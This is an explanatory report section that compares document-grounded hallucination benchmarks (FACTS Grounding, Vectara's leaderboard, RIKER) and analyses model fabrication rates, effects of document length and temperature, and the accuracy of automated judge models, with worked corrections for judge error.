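The benchmarks also test prompting, because their prompts restrict the model to the supplied text. One system prompt in FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark of long answers about documents, includes the sentence "External sources and prior knowledge must not be used." The company Vectara ranks models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. Its prompt includes the rules "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." and gives the model a set reply to use if it can't summarise the text. The error rates below are therefore for models already told to use only the source and, in Vectara's test, allowed to decline. The published results include no comparison without these instructions,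 so they don't show how many errors the instructions prevent.

### Long answers about documents

FACTS Grounding consists of human-written requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as finance, law and medicine. The model has to answer a question, summarise the document or rewrite it, usually at some length. In one request, the user asks how window-cleaning robots work and what they mean for window cleaners. The writers avoided requests that need creativity, mathematics or expert knowledge, so most failures shouldn't come from the difficulty of the subject.

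Some of the system prompts may cause errors. One requires sections with headings and exactly three bullet points each, although the user asks only which famous economists the document mentions. A model that has to fill three bullet points may add something the document doesn't contain.

Version 2 of the benchmark uses two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Each judge still fails a whole response for one unsupported claim or for evading the request, according to Cheng and colleagues' paper on the FACTS Leaderboard. For example, answering that a company "faced challenges in Q3" is evasive when the user asked for the main reasons its revenue fell. The final score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

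Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score at the launch in December 2025, at 74.2%. Newer models didn't always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, five points below its predecessor, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, nearly 20 points below GPT-5.

By March 2026, GPT-5.2 was in first place with 76.2%, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. That is only two points above the best launch score, which had a two-point margin of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then led the overall FACTS ranking with 67.7%, but that figure averages four tests. The other three cover closed-book questions, web search and images, so the overall score is a weak measure of how well a model sticks to a document.

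Scores from version 1 are much higher. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost 14 points above the released model's score on version 2. Both versions use the same requests, but the judges and their instructions differ. Most of the gap is therefore probably due to the judging, although the preview may also have behaved differently from the released model. All the scores on that list are self-reported.

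Google has an interest in the results because it sells the Gemini models. Google DeepMind (2025) put Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, in charge of testing the models and keeping part of the benchmark private. Cheng and colleagues use two judges, a Gemini model and one from OpenAI, because models tend to favour their own outputs. Google and OpenAI models took the top four places at launch, but a judge from the same company doesn't guarantee a good score, since OpenAI's o4-mini came last of the 15 models with 29.3%.

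### Summaries of news, contracts and manuals

Vectara's test is simpler. The model summarises more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including sport, medicine, law and finance. About half are complex. One is a technical manual explaining which pins on a device determine how it starts up.

HHEM, a detector made by Vectara, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries below 0.5, so a summary with one unsupported claim counts the same as a summary with several.

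Vectara leaves articles that a model declines to summarise out of its hallucination rate, but it publishes the share that the model did summarise. That share matters when comparing models with similar rates. Suppose a model declines 5% of the articles and hallucinates in 10% of its summaries. It has then hallucinated on 9.5% of all the articles. If it had also summarised the other 5% and hallucinated every time, the figure would have been 14.5%.

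Vectara launched the current version of its leaderboard just after the release of Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. The older version had only 1,000 articles, and the best models had become hard to tell apart. On the new version, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest hallucination rate at 3.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. In a snapshot reported in October 2026, the leading model had a rate of 1.8%, compared with 8.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 9.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 12.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. The new version has enough articles that chance alone would move a rate of 10% by only about 0.7 points in either direction, so the gaps between these models are real unless the detector treats their writing styles differently.

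Vectara sells HHEM and a second product that corrects hallucinations, so high error rates help its business. It keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test but also prevents outsiders from repeating it.

### Questions that the documents don't answer

The third benchmark, RIKER, needs no judge model. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) used it to test 35 models with downloadable weights. Roig works at Kamiwaza AI, which sells software for running AI models inside businesses.

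RIKER starts with a database of invented facts. A program inserts them into templates to produce documents, then generates questions from the same database. The right answer to every question is therefore known in advance, and the models can't have seen the documents in training.

Some of the questions are probes, which ask about something that appears nowhere in the documents or about a detail that a particular document leaves out. If a model gives a specific answer about something that doesn't exist, it must have fabricated that answer.

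With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated answers to 1.19% of the probes. Only seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%, and the median was about 25%. Roig used each model's lowest rate across four temperatures and up to three kinds of hardware, so a developer who had to choose a setting in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

Roig tested models from around Christmas 2025 and didn't include closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. The fabrication rates may not apply to the leading models of late 2026, so the results are most useful for showing what affects fabrication.

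### Why the results are so far apart

| Benchmark | What it scores | What counts as a failure | Lowest failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding, version 2 | A long response | Any unsupported claim, or an inadequate response | 24% (March 2026) |
| Vectara's board | A summary | A detector score below 0.5 | 1.8% (October 2026) |
| RIKER probes | An answer to a question that the documents don't answer | A fabricated answer | 1.2% at 32,000 tokens, 10.3% at 200,000 |

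Gemini 3 Pro failed 31% of the FACTS requests but only 13.6% of Vectara's summaries, even though both benchmarks use documents of up to 32,000 tokens. This may be partly because FACTS responses contain more claims. If each claim had a 1.5% chance of being unsupported on both tests, independently of the others, a summary with ten claims would fail 14% of the time and a response with 25 claims would fail 31% of the time. FACTS also counts vague responses as failures, while Vectara's rate doesn't.

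Vectara found consistently higher hallucination rates on complex articles than on simple ones, so a developer whose documents are technical manuals should expect an error rate higher than the overall one.

RIKER's fabrication rate, by contrast, covers only questions that the text doesn't answer, so its effect on users depends on how often they ask such questions. DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated answers to 6.35% of these questions and got 2.8% of the questions about single documents wrong. At those rates, if 50 of every 1,000 questions had no answer in the documents, it would fabricate about 3 answers and get about 26 of the other questions wrong. If 500 had no answer, it would fabricate about 32 and get about 14 of the others wrong.

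### Finding facts and refusing to invent them

A model that is good at finding facts in a document may still invent facts that aren't there. The table shows four of the models that Roig tested with 32,000 tokens of documents:

| Model | Single-document questions answered correctly | Probes answered with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.1 | 98.2% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% |
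| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% |

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were almost equally good at finding facts, but Llama fabricated nearly 15 times as often. They would have scored about the same on a test with only answerable questions.

To find a fact, the model has to locate one matching passage, while refusing correctly requires it to establish that no passage matches and then say so instead of giving a plausible answer. Training may reward finding facts much more than refusing correctly, for the same reason that closed-book tests reward guessing.

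Models that find more facts tend to fabricate less. Roig calls this correlation weak, but it is about −0.7 across the published scores for all 35 models. Much of it comes from very small models that find few facts and fabricate often. Among models that find most of the facts, which are the ones a developer would consider, the fabrication rate is still hard to predict without testing.

Larger models don't reliably fabricate less, either. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 fabricated on 40% of the probes, the 70-billion version on 50% and the 405-billion version on 27%. The GLM models, from another developer, mostly did much better at this length. Roig infers that resistance to fabrication comes mainly from training. That seems likely, although the study compared finished models and didn't vary their training.

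### Longer documents

The next table shows how the lowest fabrication rate of six of the models changed as Roig gave them more text:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
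| Llama 4 Scout | 44.4% | 52.2% | 52.1% |

Of the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 19 fabricated more with the longer text and seven fabricated less. The median change in fabrication rate was a rise of about four percentage points. Roig reports that the lowest rate nearly tripled between the two lengths, which is true of GLM 4.5, but most models changed much less in relative terms.

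At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested fabricated on more than 10% of the probes. The five models with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens weren't among them, because Roig left out models that weren't built for texts of that length. So we can't conclude that GLM 4.5 or a similar model would have exceeded 10% if it could handle that much text.

Comparing the same 11 models at all three lengths is fairer. Their median fabrication rate was 23% at 32,000 tokens, 22% at 128,000 and 41% at 200,000. GLM 4.6 and a few others were already fabricating more by 128,000 tokens.

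Longer documents also made models worse at answering questions that did have answers. Overall accuracy fell by a median of 10 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. It fell most on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B got 93% of these right at 32,000 tokens but only 61% at 200,000. At that length, it still got 82% of the single-document questions right.

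A model's advertised capacity can be misleading. GLM 4.6 accepts 200,000 tokens, but its overall accuracy fell from 93% at 32,000 tokens to 38% at 200,000. Testing it only on short documents would not reveal this drop.

Vectara's results also show generally higher hallucination rates for longer articles. In both tests, though, other things change along with length. A longer RIKER prompt contains more documents, and so more names and figures that a model could confuse with the ones in the question.

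One remedy is to send the model only the passages that a search program selects as relevant. This shortens the prompt, but the search may miss the passage that contains the answer. The supplied text then doesn't answer the user's question, as with RIKER's probes, and it becomes even more important for the model to report that the answer is missing.

### Temperature

Developers often set the temperature to zero for factual work. Roig tested this practice by comparing temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, running each setup eight times. Across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, a temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of cases and the lowest fabrication rate in 47%.

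A temperature of zero looks like a reasonable default for preventing fabrication, though not the best choice for every model. Roig concludes from the second figure that it can increase hallucination for most models, but that figure compares zero with the other three settings combined. Zero had the lowest fabrication rate in 42 of the 90 cases, when about a quarter would be expected if temperature made no difference. The other three settings averaged 16 each.

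Temperature usually has little effect on accuracy. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about two points of overall accuracy, while the gap between the best and worst models was more than 70 points.

A temperature of zero has a clearer drawback with long documents, where the model can get stuck repeating itself until it reaches the output limit. If the most probable continuation is a repetition, nothing at this setting breaks the loop. With 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish 14% of its responses at a temperature of zero and 2% at a temperature of 1. For GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, the shares were 2.6% and 0.05%. Roig suggests 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise, though short documents need it less because most models rarely got stuck at 32,000 tokens.

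The software that runs a model can matter more than its temperature. At 32,000 tokens and a temperature of zero, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated on 6.35% of the probes on Nvidia servers and 14.38% on AMD servers. Roig suspects that an older version of the software on the AMD machines caused the difference, not the chips, because other models performed almost identically on both kinds of server.

### Why reasoning models did badly on summaries

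When Vectara launched its new leaderboard, some of the most capable models did surprisingly badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1, which can all reason at length before answering, had hallucination rates above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, had a rate less than a third as high.

Vectara's instruction not to infer may be part of the reason. If an article says that a factory opened in 1990 and closed ten years later, a summary that says it closed in 2000 is correct, but the model had to infer the year. A model trained to draw conclusions may make such inferences more often, and some of them will go beyond what the text supports.

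Reasoning also adds text that doesn't come from the article. If a model writes down a guess or something it remembers while reasoning, its summary is then based partly on that statement. A model that summarizes without reasoning first has only the article and the instructions in its context. It may also copy more of the original wording, which makes unsupported claims less likely.

These explanations are plausible but untested. The models on the leaderboard differ in size and training as well as in whether they reason, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of reasoning. A better experiment would be to have the same model summarise the same articles with reasoning on and off, and compare summaries of similar length.

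Other tests don't show that reasoning models generally hallucinate more. Vectara has a second leaderboard, whose judge model is given examples of human-annotated summaries. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 9.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.5% for o3-mini, both reasoning models, and 15.9% for GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reason, had the lowest rates among the models listed, at 6.3% and 6.7%. The reasoning models' poor results on the main leaderboard may therefore depend on its articles, prompt or detector.

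On FACTS, GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, but the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored 9 and 16 points lower. The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* ranks GPT-5 with its thinking mode first among 37 models tested in Chinese. That ranking covers both factual errors and departures from the context, so a model could rank first without being the best at staying within a document.

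The pattern on Vectara's main board had weakened only slightly by October 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 8.7% was an improvement on GPT-5, and Argon's 12.1% was slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6%. But the rates for Astra, Opus 5.5 and Argon were still about five to seven times the leading model's. The most capable models are still not the safest choice for short summaries under these rules, whether or not reasoning is the cause.

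### Models that rarely guess can still write ungrounded summaries

Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of only 4% on AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test described earlier, but 12.1% of its summaries on Vectara's board contained hallucinations. GPT-6 Astra has the opposite profile. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a closed-book hallucination rate of 51% for Astra at its maximum effort setting, yet it did better than Argon on summaries. (Astra's closed-book result dates from September, before the test was revised, so it isn't strictly comparable with Argon's. The revision is unlikely to account for such a large gap.)

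Abstention explains much of the difference. On a closed-book question, Argon can avoid an error by declining to answer. When it is given a readable article, it usually has no reason to decline, and it has to make a series of claims. Its tendency to abstain on obscure facts doesn't help it detect that it has changed a figure or misattributed a quotation.

The two rates measure different things, so they don't show that Argon is less reliable when it has a document. The closed-book rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions Argon didn't get right, while Vectara's is the share of summaries with at least one failure. If a typical summary made ten claims, a rate of 12.1% would correspond to errors in about 1.3% of claims.

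The comparison does show that a low closed-book rate is a poor reason to choose a model for summarising documents. GPT-6 Astra's closed-book rate fell to 51%, from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but developers shouldn't expect a similar improvement in its summaries.

### When professional work requires inference

A rule against inference makes sense for a news summary, but it can be wrong for professional documents. Doctors, for example, write SOAP notes, which record the patient's account, the examination findings, the doctor's assessment and the treatment plan. A good note may record "my heart keeps racing" as palpitations, and it may also contain a diagnosis that nobody stated during the conversation.

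*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Chiranthan, 2026) evaluated notes that language models wrote from transcripts. The average hallucination rate was 35% when anything not explicitly in the transcript counted as a hallucination. It fell to 9% after Chiranthan changed the evaluator's prompt and let the evaluator use structured medical vocabularies, so that it could accept valid clinical inferences. Chiranthan describes the remaining cases as genuine safety concerns.

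About three quarters of the apparent hallucinations therefore disappeared without any change to the notes. That is a larger drop than most of the prompts in this report achieved by changing what a model wrote. Human annotators also have to choose what to count, as Bao and colleagues found with benign additions to summaries.

The lower figure may be too low, because an evaluator that accepts reasonable inferences may also accept a diagnosis that fits the transcript but not the patient. Only clinicians who know the case could say how often that happens. The literal rule is too strict, because it treats a standard medical term as the same kind of error as an invented symptom.

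This affects the prompt as well as the evaluation. A model that followed Vectara's wording would leave the diagnosis out of a SOAP note, which would make the note more grounded but less useful. A developer could instead allow inferences and ask the model to label them, so a doctor could check the diagnosis separately from the record of what the patient said.

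## How reliably automated judges find unsupported claims

Most published groundedness scores come from a detector. Vectara's HHEM program classifies summaries as hallucinated or not, and two judge models determine which responses pass FACTS Grounding. The detector's mistakes therefore affect the score, and replacing the detector can change every model's score on a leaderboard.

### How a classifier and a judge model reach a verdict

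HHEM is a classifier, a small model trained for one task, which here is scoring a summary against its source. Developers train such classifiers on labeled examples, adjusting the weights until the scores match the labels. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, describe a public version, HHEM-2.1-Open, which has 110 million parameters and was trained partly on RAGTruth. It takes little compute to run on thousands of summaries, but its score doesn't show which claim is unsupported.

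A judge model is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that describes the checking task. One of the prompts in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* tells the judge to label a response sentence by sentence. In its worked example, the source states only that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits:

- "Apples are red" is supported, and the judge must quote the words that support it.
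- "Bananas are green" is contradictory.
- "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, because the source doesn't mention prices.
- "Enjoy your fruit!" doesn't need support.

The labels and quotations make a verdict easier to check, but the judge generates them too, so they can also be wrong.

### How often the FACTS judges agree with people

Before choosing GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges for version 2 of FACTS Grounding, Cheng and colleagues compared several candidates with human ratings of 320 responses. They published percentages, not counts, but these counts reproduce them:

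| Judge's verdict | Grounded, according to people (252) | Ungrounded, according to people (68) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 accepts | 183 | 22 |
| GPT-5 rejects | 69 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts | 210 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash rejects | 42 | 33 |

GPT-5 accepted 73% of the grounded responses and rejected 68% of the ungrounded ones. Gemini accepted 83% of the grounded responses but rejected 49% of the ungrounded ones.

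Cheng and colleagues chose the judges by macro-F1, which was about 65% for both. To calculate it for GPT-5, we start with the ungrounded responses. GPT-5 rejected 115 responses, of which 46 were ungrounded, so its precision is 40%. It caught 46 of the 68 ungrounded responses, so its recall is 68%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 50%

The same calculation for the grounded responses gives an F1 score of 80%. Macro-F1, the average of the two F1 scores, gives the ungrounded responses as much weight as the grounded ones, although there are far fewer of them. A judge that accepted every response would be right 79% of the time, more often than GPT-5 (72%) or Gemini (76%), but its F1 for ungrounded responses would be zero and its macro-F1 only 44%.

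### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If we know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, we can estimate the true rate from the measured one. Let θ be the true share of grounded responses. Sensitivity, s, is the share of grounded responses that the judge accepts, and specificity, c, is the share of ungrounded responses that it rejects. The judge accepts some responses correctly and others by mistake, so the measured rate is

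> p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives p = θ(s + c − 1) + 1 − c, and therefore

> θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. The formula also works for the average of two judges if we average their sensitivities and specificities. For the FACTS judges, the average sensitivity is 78.0% and the average specificity is 58.1%.

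A perfectly grounded model would therefore score only about 78%, because the judges would wrongly reject the rest of its responses. A model that never gave a grounded response would still score about 42%. The table applies the formula to some of the published scores:

| Model | FACTS Grounding score | Estimated share of grounded responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77% |
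| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 56% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 22% |
| o3 | 36.2% | −16% |

A score near 75% therefore corresponds to a true rate of roughly 92%, which means that about 8% of the responses contained unsupported claims, not a quarter. The measured and true rates are equal at about 66%. Published scores are too low above that point and too high below it. A one-point difference between two scores corresponds to a difference of about 2.8 points in the true rates.

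Even a low error rate per claim can make the maximum score this low. If each response contains 25 claims and a judge wrongly rejects 1% of supported claims, with each error independent of the others, it would accept only 78% of fully grounded responses.

### When the correction fails

A negative share of grounded responses is impossible, so at least one of the formula's assumptions must be wrong for o3. The formula assumes that the judges make errors at the same rate for every model. But a response with five unsupported claims is probably easier to catch than a response with one, so the judges' specificity may be higher for weak models and lower for strong ones. If their specificity for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 40% instead of 58%, the model's estimated share of grounded responses would fall from 90% to 79%.

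The benchmark's separate check for evasive responses also affects the scores, and in version 1 it lowered them by 1–5%. If it took three points off Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, the estimate for that model would rise to 98%. For o3, it would have to take off nearly six points to raise the estimate to zero.

The human ratings also cover only 68 ungrounded responses, so sampling error alone could put the maximum score anywhere from about 73% to 83%. The 95% margin of error for Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate is 11 to 14 points either way, depending on how often the two judges make the same mistakes. Cheng and colleagues also used the same 320 rated responses to choose the judges, which may make those judges look slightly better than they are.

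The formula also depends on the human ratings being correct. A person can overlook one unsupported claim in a long response, so some of GPT-5's 69 apparent false alarms may be correct detections. In that case, the true maximum would be higher than 78%.

If the judges' error rates were the same for every model, their scores would be wrong but the ranking would still be right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the error rates differ. Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 1.09 for Gemma 3 12B's, barely better than guessing, which gives 1. Applying one shared correction to both models could place the less accurate model ahead with high confidence. In a simulation where the two sums differed by 0.3, the corrected comparison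 was worse than the uncorrected one.

Correcting each model separately avoids this problem but requires human labels for each one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) calculated in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that, if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the corrected judge gives a more precise result than the human labels alone. The FACTS judges are well below that. If people rated 320 of one model's responses and found 90% of them grounded, the margin of error would be only about three points.

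### Vectara's classifier and FaithBench

Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, tested HHEM-2.1-Open on four collections of summaries with human labels. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries caught and the share of sound summaries passed, so guessing gives 50%. HHEM averaged 66%, ranging from 53% to 77%. It did better than Llama 3.1 8B, a model about 70 times larger, with either of the two prompts for judging whole summaries. GPT-4o reached 77% with the better of those prompts.

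The low rates on Vectara's leaderboard are therefore very uncertain. If HHEM never raised a false alarm, a balanced accuracy of 66% would mean it caught only 32% of hallucinated summaries, and the leading model's rate of 1.8% would mean a true rate of nearly 6%. If all the flagged summaries were false alarms, the true rate could be zero. The human-labelled summaries came from older models, and Vectara has since rebuilt the leaderboard, so HHEM's accuracy on the current version could be quite different.

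*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and found that it caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. A judge that insensitive could report a failure rate of zero even if there were many failures.

HHEM did worst on FaithBench (Bao et al., 2024), a collection of summaries on which automatic checkers, including HHEM and GPT-4o, had disagreed. In the original test, GPT-4 Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy, 58%, while GPT-4o had 56% and HHEM-2.1-Open had 51%. These results measure performance on the cases hardest for the detectors, not on ordinary summaries.

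Human annotators also found these cases hard. When they worked alone, their agreement in some batches was no better than chance. Agreement rose substantially after they discussed their differences, but it remained low for benign cases and those they labelled "questionable".

### Showing the judge human labels

FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives an automated judge examples of errors in other summaries of the same article. FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, so the prompt can include nine with their human annotations while the judge assesses the tenth. The annotations mark the unsupported words and explain where they depart from the source.

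A poster by Tamber and colleagues shows how subtle these errors can be. A news article described a chemical as "reportedly carcinogenic", but Grok-3's summary called it carcinogenic. The article also said a factory had been planned for the city of Xiamen before public anger led the government to move it elsewhere. The summary said the factory "was relocated from Xiamen", which implies that it had operated there. FaithJudge flagged both changes.

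With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, these were FaithJudge's verdicts on the 750 summaries in FaithBench:

| Human label | Summaries | Flagged as hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 (81%) |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| Benign | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| Consistent | 203 | 27 (13%) |

FaithJudge flagged 81% of unwanted hallucinations and accepted 87% of consistent summaries. Its balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with 69% for the same model with a FACTS prompt and no examples. With more examples, the judge caught more hallucinations but raised slightly more false alarms.

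The examples helped less on easier material. They raised balanced accuracy from 80% to 85% on RAGTruth's summaries and from 82% to 85% on its question-answering task.

FaithJudge also ranked models more like the human annotators did than Vectara's HHEM leaderboard did. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, the leaderboard put 16 in the opposite order from the human annotations, while FaithJudge reversed only six. A random ranking would reverse about 22. FaithJudge had an advantage in this comparison because its prompts contained human labels for the same articles. Its need for these labels is also its main limitation, since it can't assess a summary of a new document until people have annotated other summaries of that document.

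### The judge's own prompt

A judge's verdicts depend on its instructions, just as a model's answers do. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5 with the version 1 prompt and a slightly modified one for version 2. The 320 responses were the same both times:

| GPT-5's prompt | Grounded responses accepted | Ungrounded responses rejected | All responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 93% | 28% | 88% |
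| Version 2 | 73% | 68% | 64% |

Human raters considered 79% of the responses grounded, so GPT-5 was too lenient with the old prompt and too strict with the new one. The change in the judge's prompt caused the entire 24-point difference.

This helps explain why scores fell between versions of the benchmark. The three judges in version 1 wrongly rejected an average of 11% of grounded responses in their own validation test, so a perfectly grounded model would have scored about 89%. In version 2, it would score about 78%. This difference accounts for most of the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on the two versions.

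The prompt had an even larger effect on GPT-4o. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* compared seven templates on about 400 responses. With a template adapted from SimpleQA, GPT-4o accepted 98% of the ungrounded responses. With one that included an instruction to double-check its verdicts, it accepted 18%, but it also rejected 39% of the grounded responses. The template with the highest macro-F1 required a label and a supporting quotation for each sentence. With that template, GPT-4o accepted 32% of the ungrounded responses and rejected 17% of the grounded ones.

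Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, gave open models a simpler task. Each model saw a sentence and two paraphrases or translations of it, and had to identify the one containing a hallucination. They tried six prompts, some of which used the word "hallucination" and some of which asked which version contradicted or supported the original. These are the F1 scores for English paraphrases:

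| Model | Worst prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 76% | 86% |
| Llama 3 70B | 69% | 94% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 41% | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 87% |

Gogoulou and colleagues describe performance as stable overall, with some exceptions, but two of these four models scored more than twice as high with their best prompt as with their worst. For three of the four, the best prompt asked which version *supports* the original, and the researchers then reversed the answer. Some of the low scores came from invalid answers, such as a claim that both versions were hallucinations, rather than wrong choices. A small classifier trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from another scored 90%, better than three of the four models did with any prompt.

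A judge prompt that works well with one model may make another accept nearly every claim, so a developer who adopts someone else's prompt should retest it with the model that will do the judging.

### Why researchers still use judges, and how current ones perform

Benchmarks use automated judges mainly because of scale. FACTS Grounding has 1,719 requests, so testing 15 models on all of them produces nearly 26,000 long responses. People could read a sample, but not the full set every time a company releases a model. An automated judge also applies the same prompt to every response, while human annotators may have different standards. But automated judges can be biased too. In version 1 of FACTS Grounding, models rated their own outputs an average of 3.23% higher than those of other models.

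The judges in FACTS version 2 date from 2025, and newer models do well on some narrower tasks. On short factual questions, GPT-5-mini agreed with human annotators 99% of the time, according to *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026). GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview also gave the same verdict on nearly 98% of the answers they all judged, but Gemini's safety filters made it skip almost 30% of the items.

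*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol's three-way verdicts with those of three graduate annotators. The verdicts matched on 90–93% of responses and ranked the four tested models in the same order. The judge scored every model about one to two points higher than the annotators did.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested language models as judges of whether sources support claims, a task close to the one in a groundedness benchmark. One annotator found 46 unsupported claims in a sample of 101. Gemini 3 Flash caught all of them, GPT-5.2 missed one and Grok 4.1 Fast missed seven. Each judge wrongly flagged three to five of the 55 supported claims.

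Those results may be too favourable because the researchers chose a sample in which Gemini had accepted about half of the claims and rejected the rest. If Gemini accepts most claims in practice, even a low error rate among the accepted ones could mean many missed errors. Agreement with a second annotator was also lower, at 80–90%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that this annotator considered supported, which the researchers attribute to the model's stricter treatment of overstatement.

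A judge's average can be accurate even if many of its individual verdicts are not. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate the groundedness of a student-support chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. Its average was 1.67, compared with 1.63 for human raters. But Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.40 for groundedness and 0.14 for correctness. A judge like this might be good enough for estimating the chatbot's overall groundedness, but not for deciding which answers to block.

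Detectors still struggle with long documents. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors on four collections of document-based answers. All five had F1 scores above 80% on HaluEval, but none reached 70% on the collections of naturally occurring errors. On one of these, F1 was 9 to 23 points lower for source texts of more than 5,000 characters than for short ones. FACTS documents can be more than 100,000 characters long. The high agreement on short answers and single claims is therefore weak evidence that a current model could reliably judge a long FACTS response.

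### Scoring against known answers

Judges have a much easier task when they are given a list of errors to look for. For *MonperrusBench* (2026), Monperrus asked language models for his own biography and marked the false statements himself. He then gave judge models a list of these falsehoods and asked which ones appeared in each biography. F1 ranged from 29% for GPT-4o mini to 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5.2 at 74% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 81%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini both found 88% of the known errors, but 35% of GPT-5.2's flags were wrong, compared with 1% of Gemini's.

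A judge that checks answers against a list of falsehoods can't find one that isn't on the list, so a model may not be penalized for inventing a new one. RIKER avoids that problem because the right answer to each of its questions is known in advance. Neither method can fully check a free-form summary of an ordinary document, because nobody can list every false statement a model might add.
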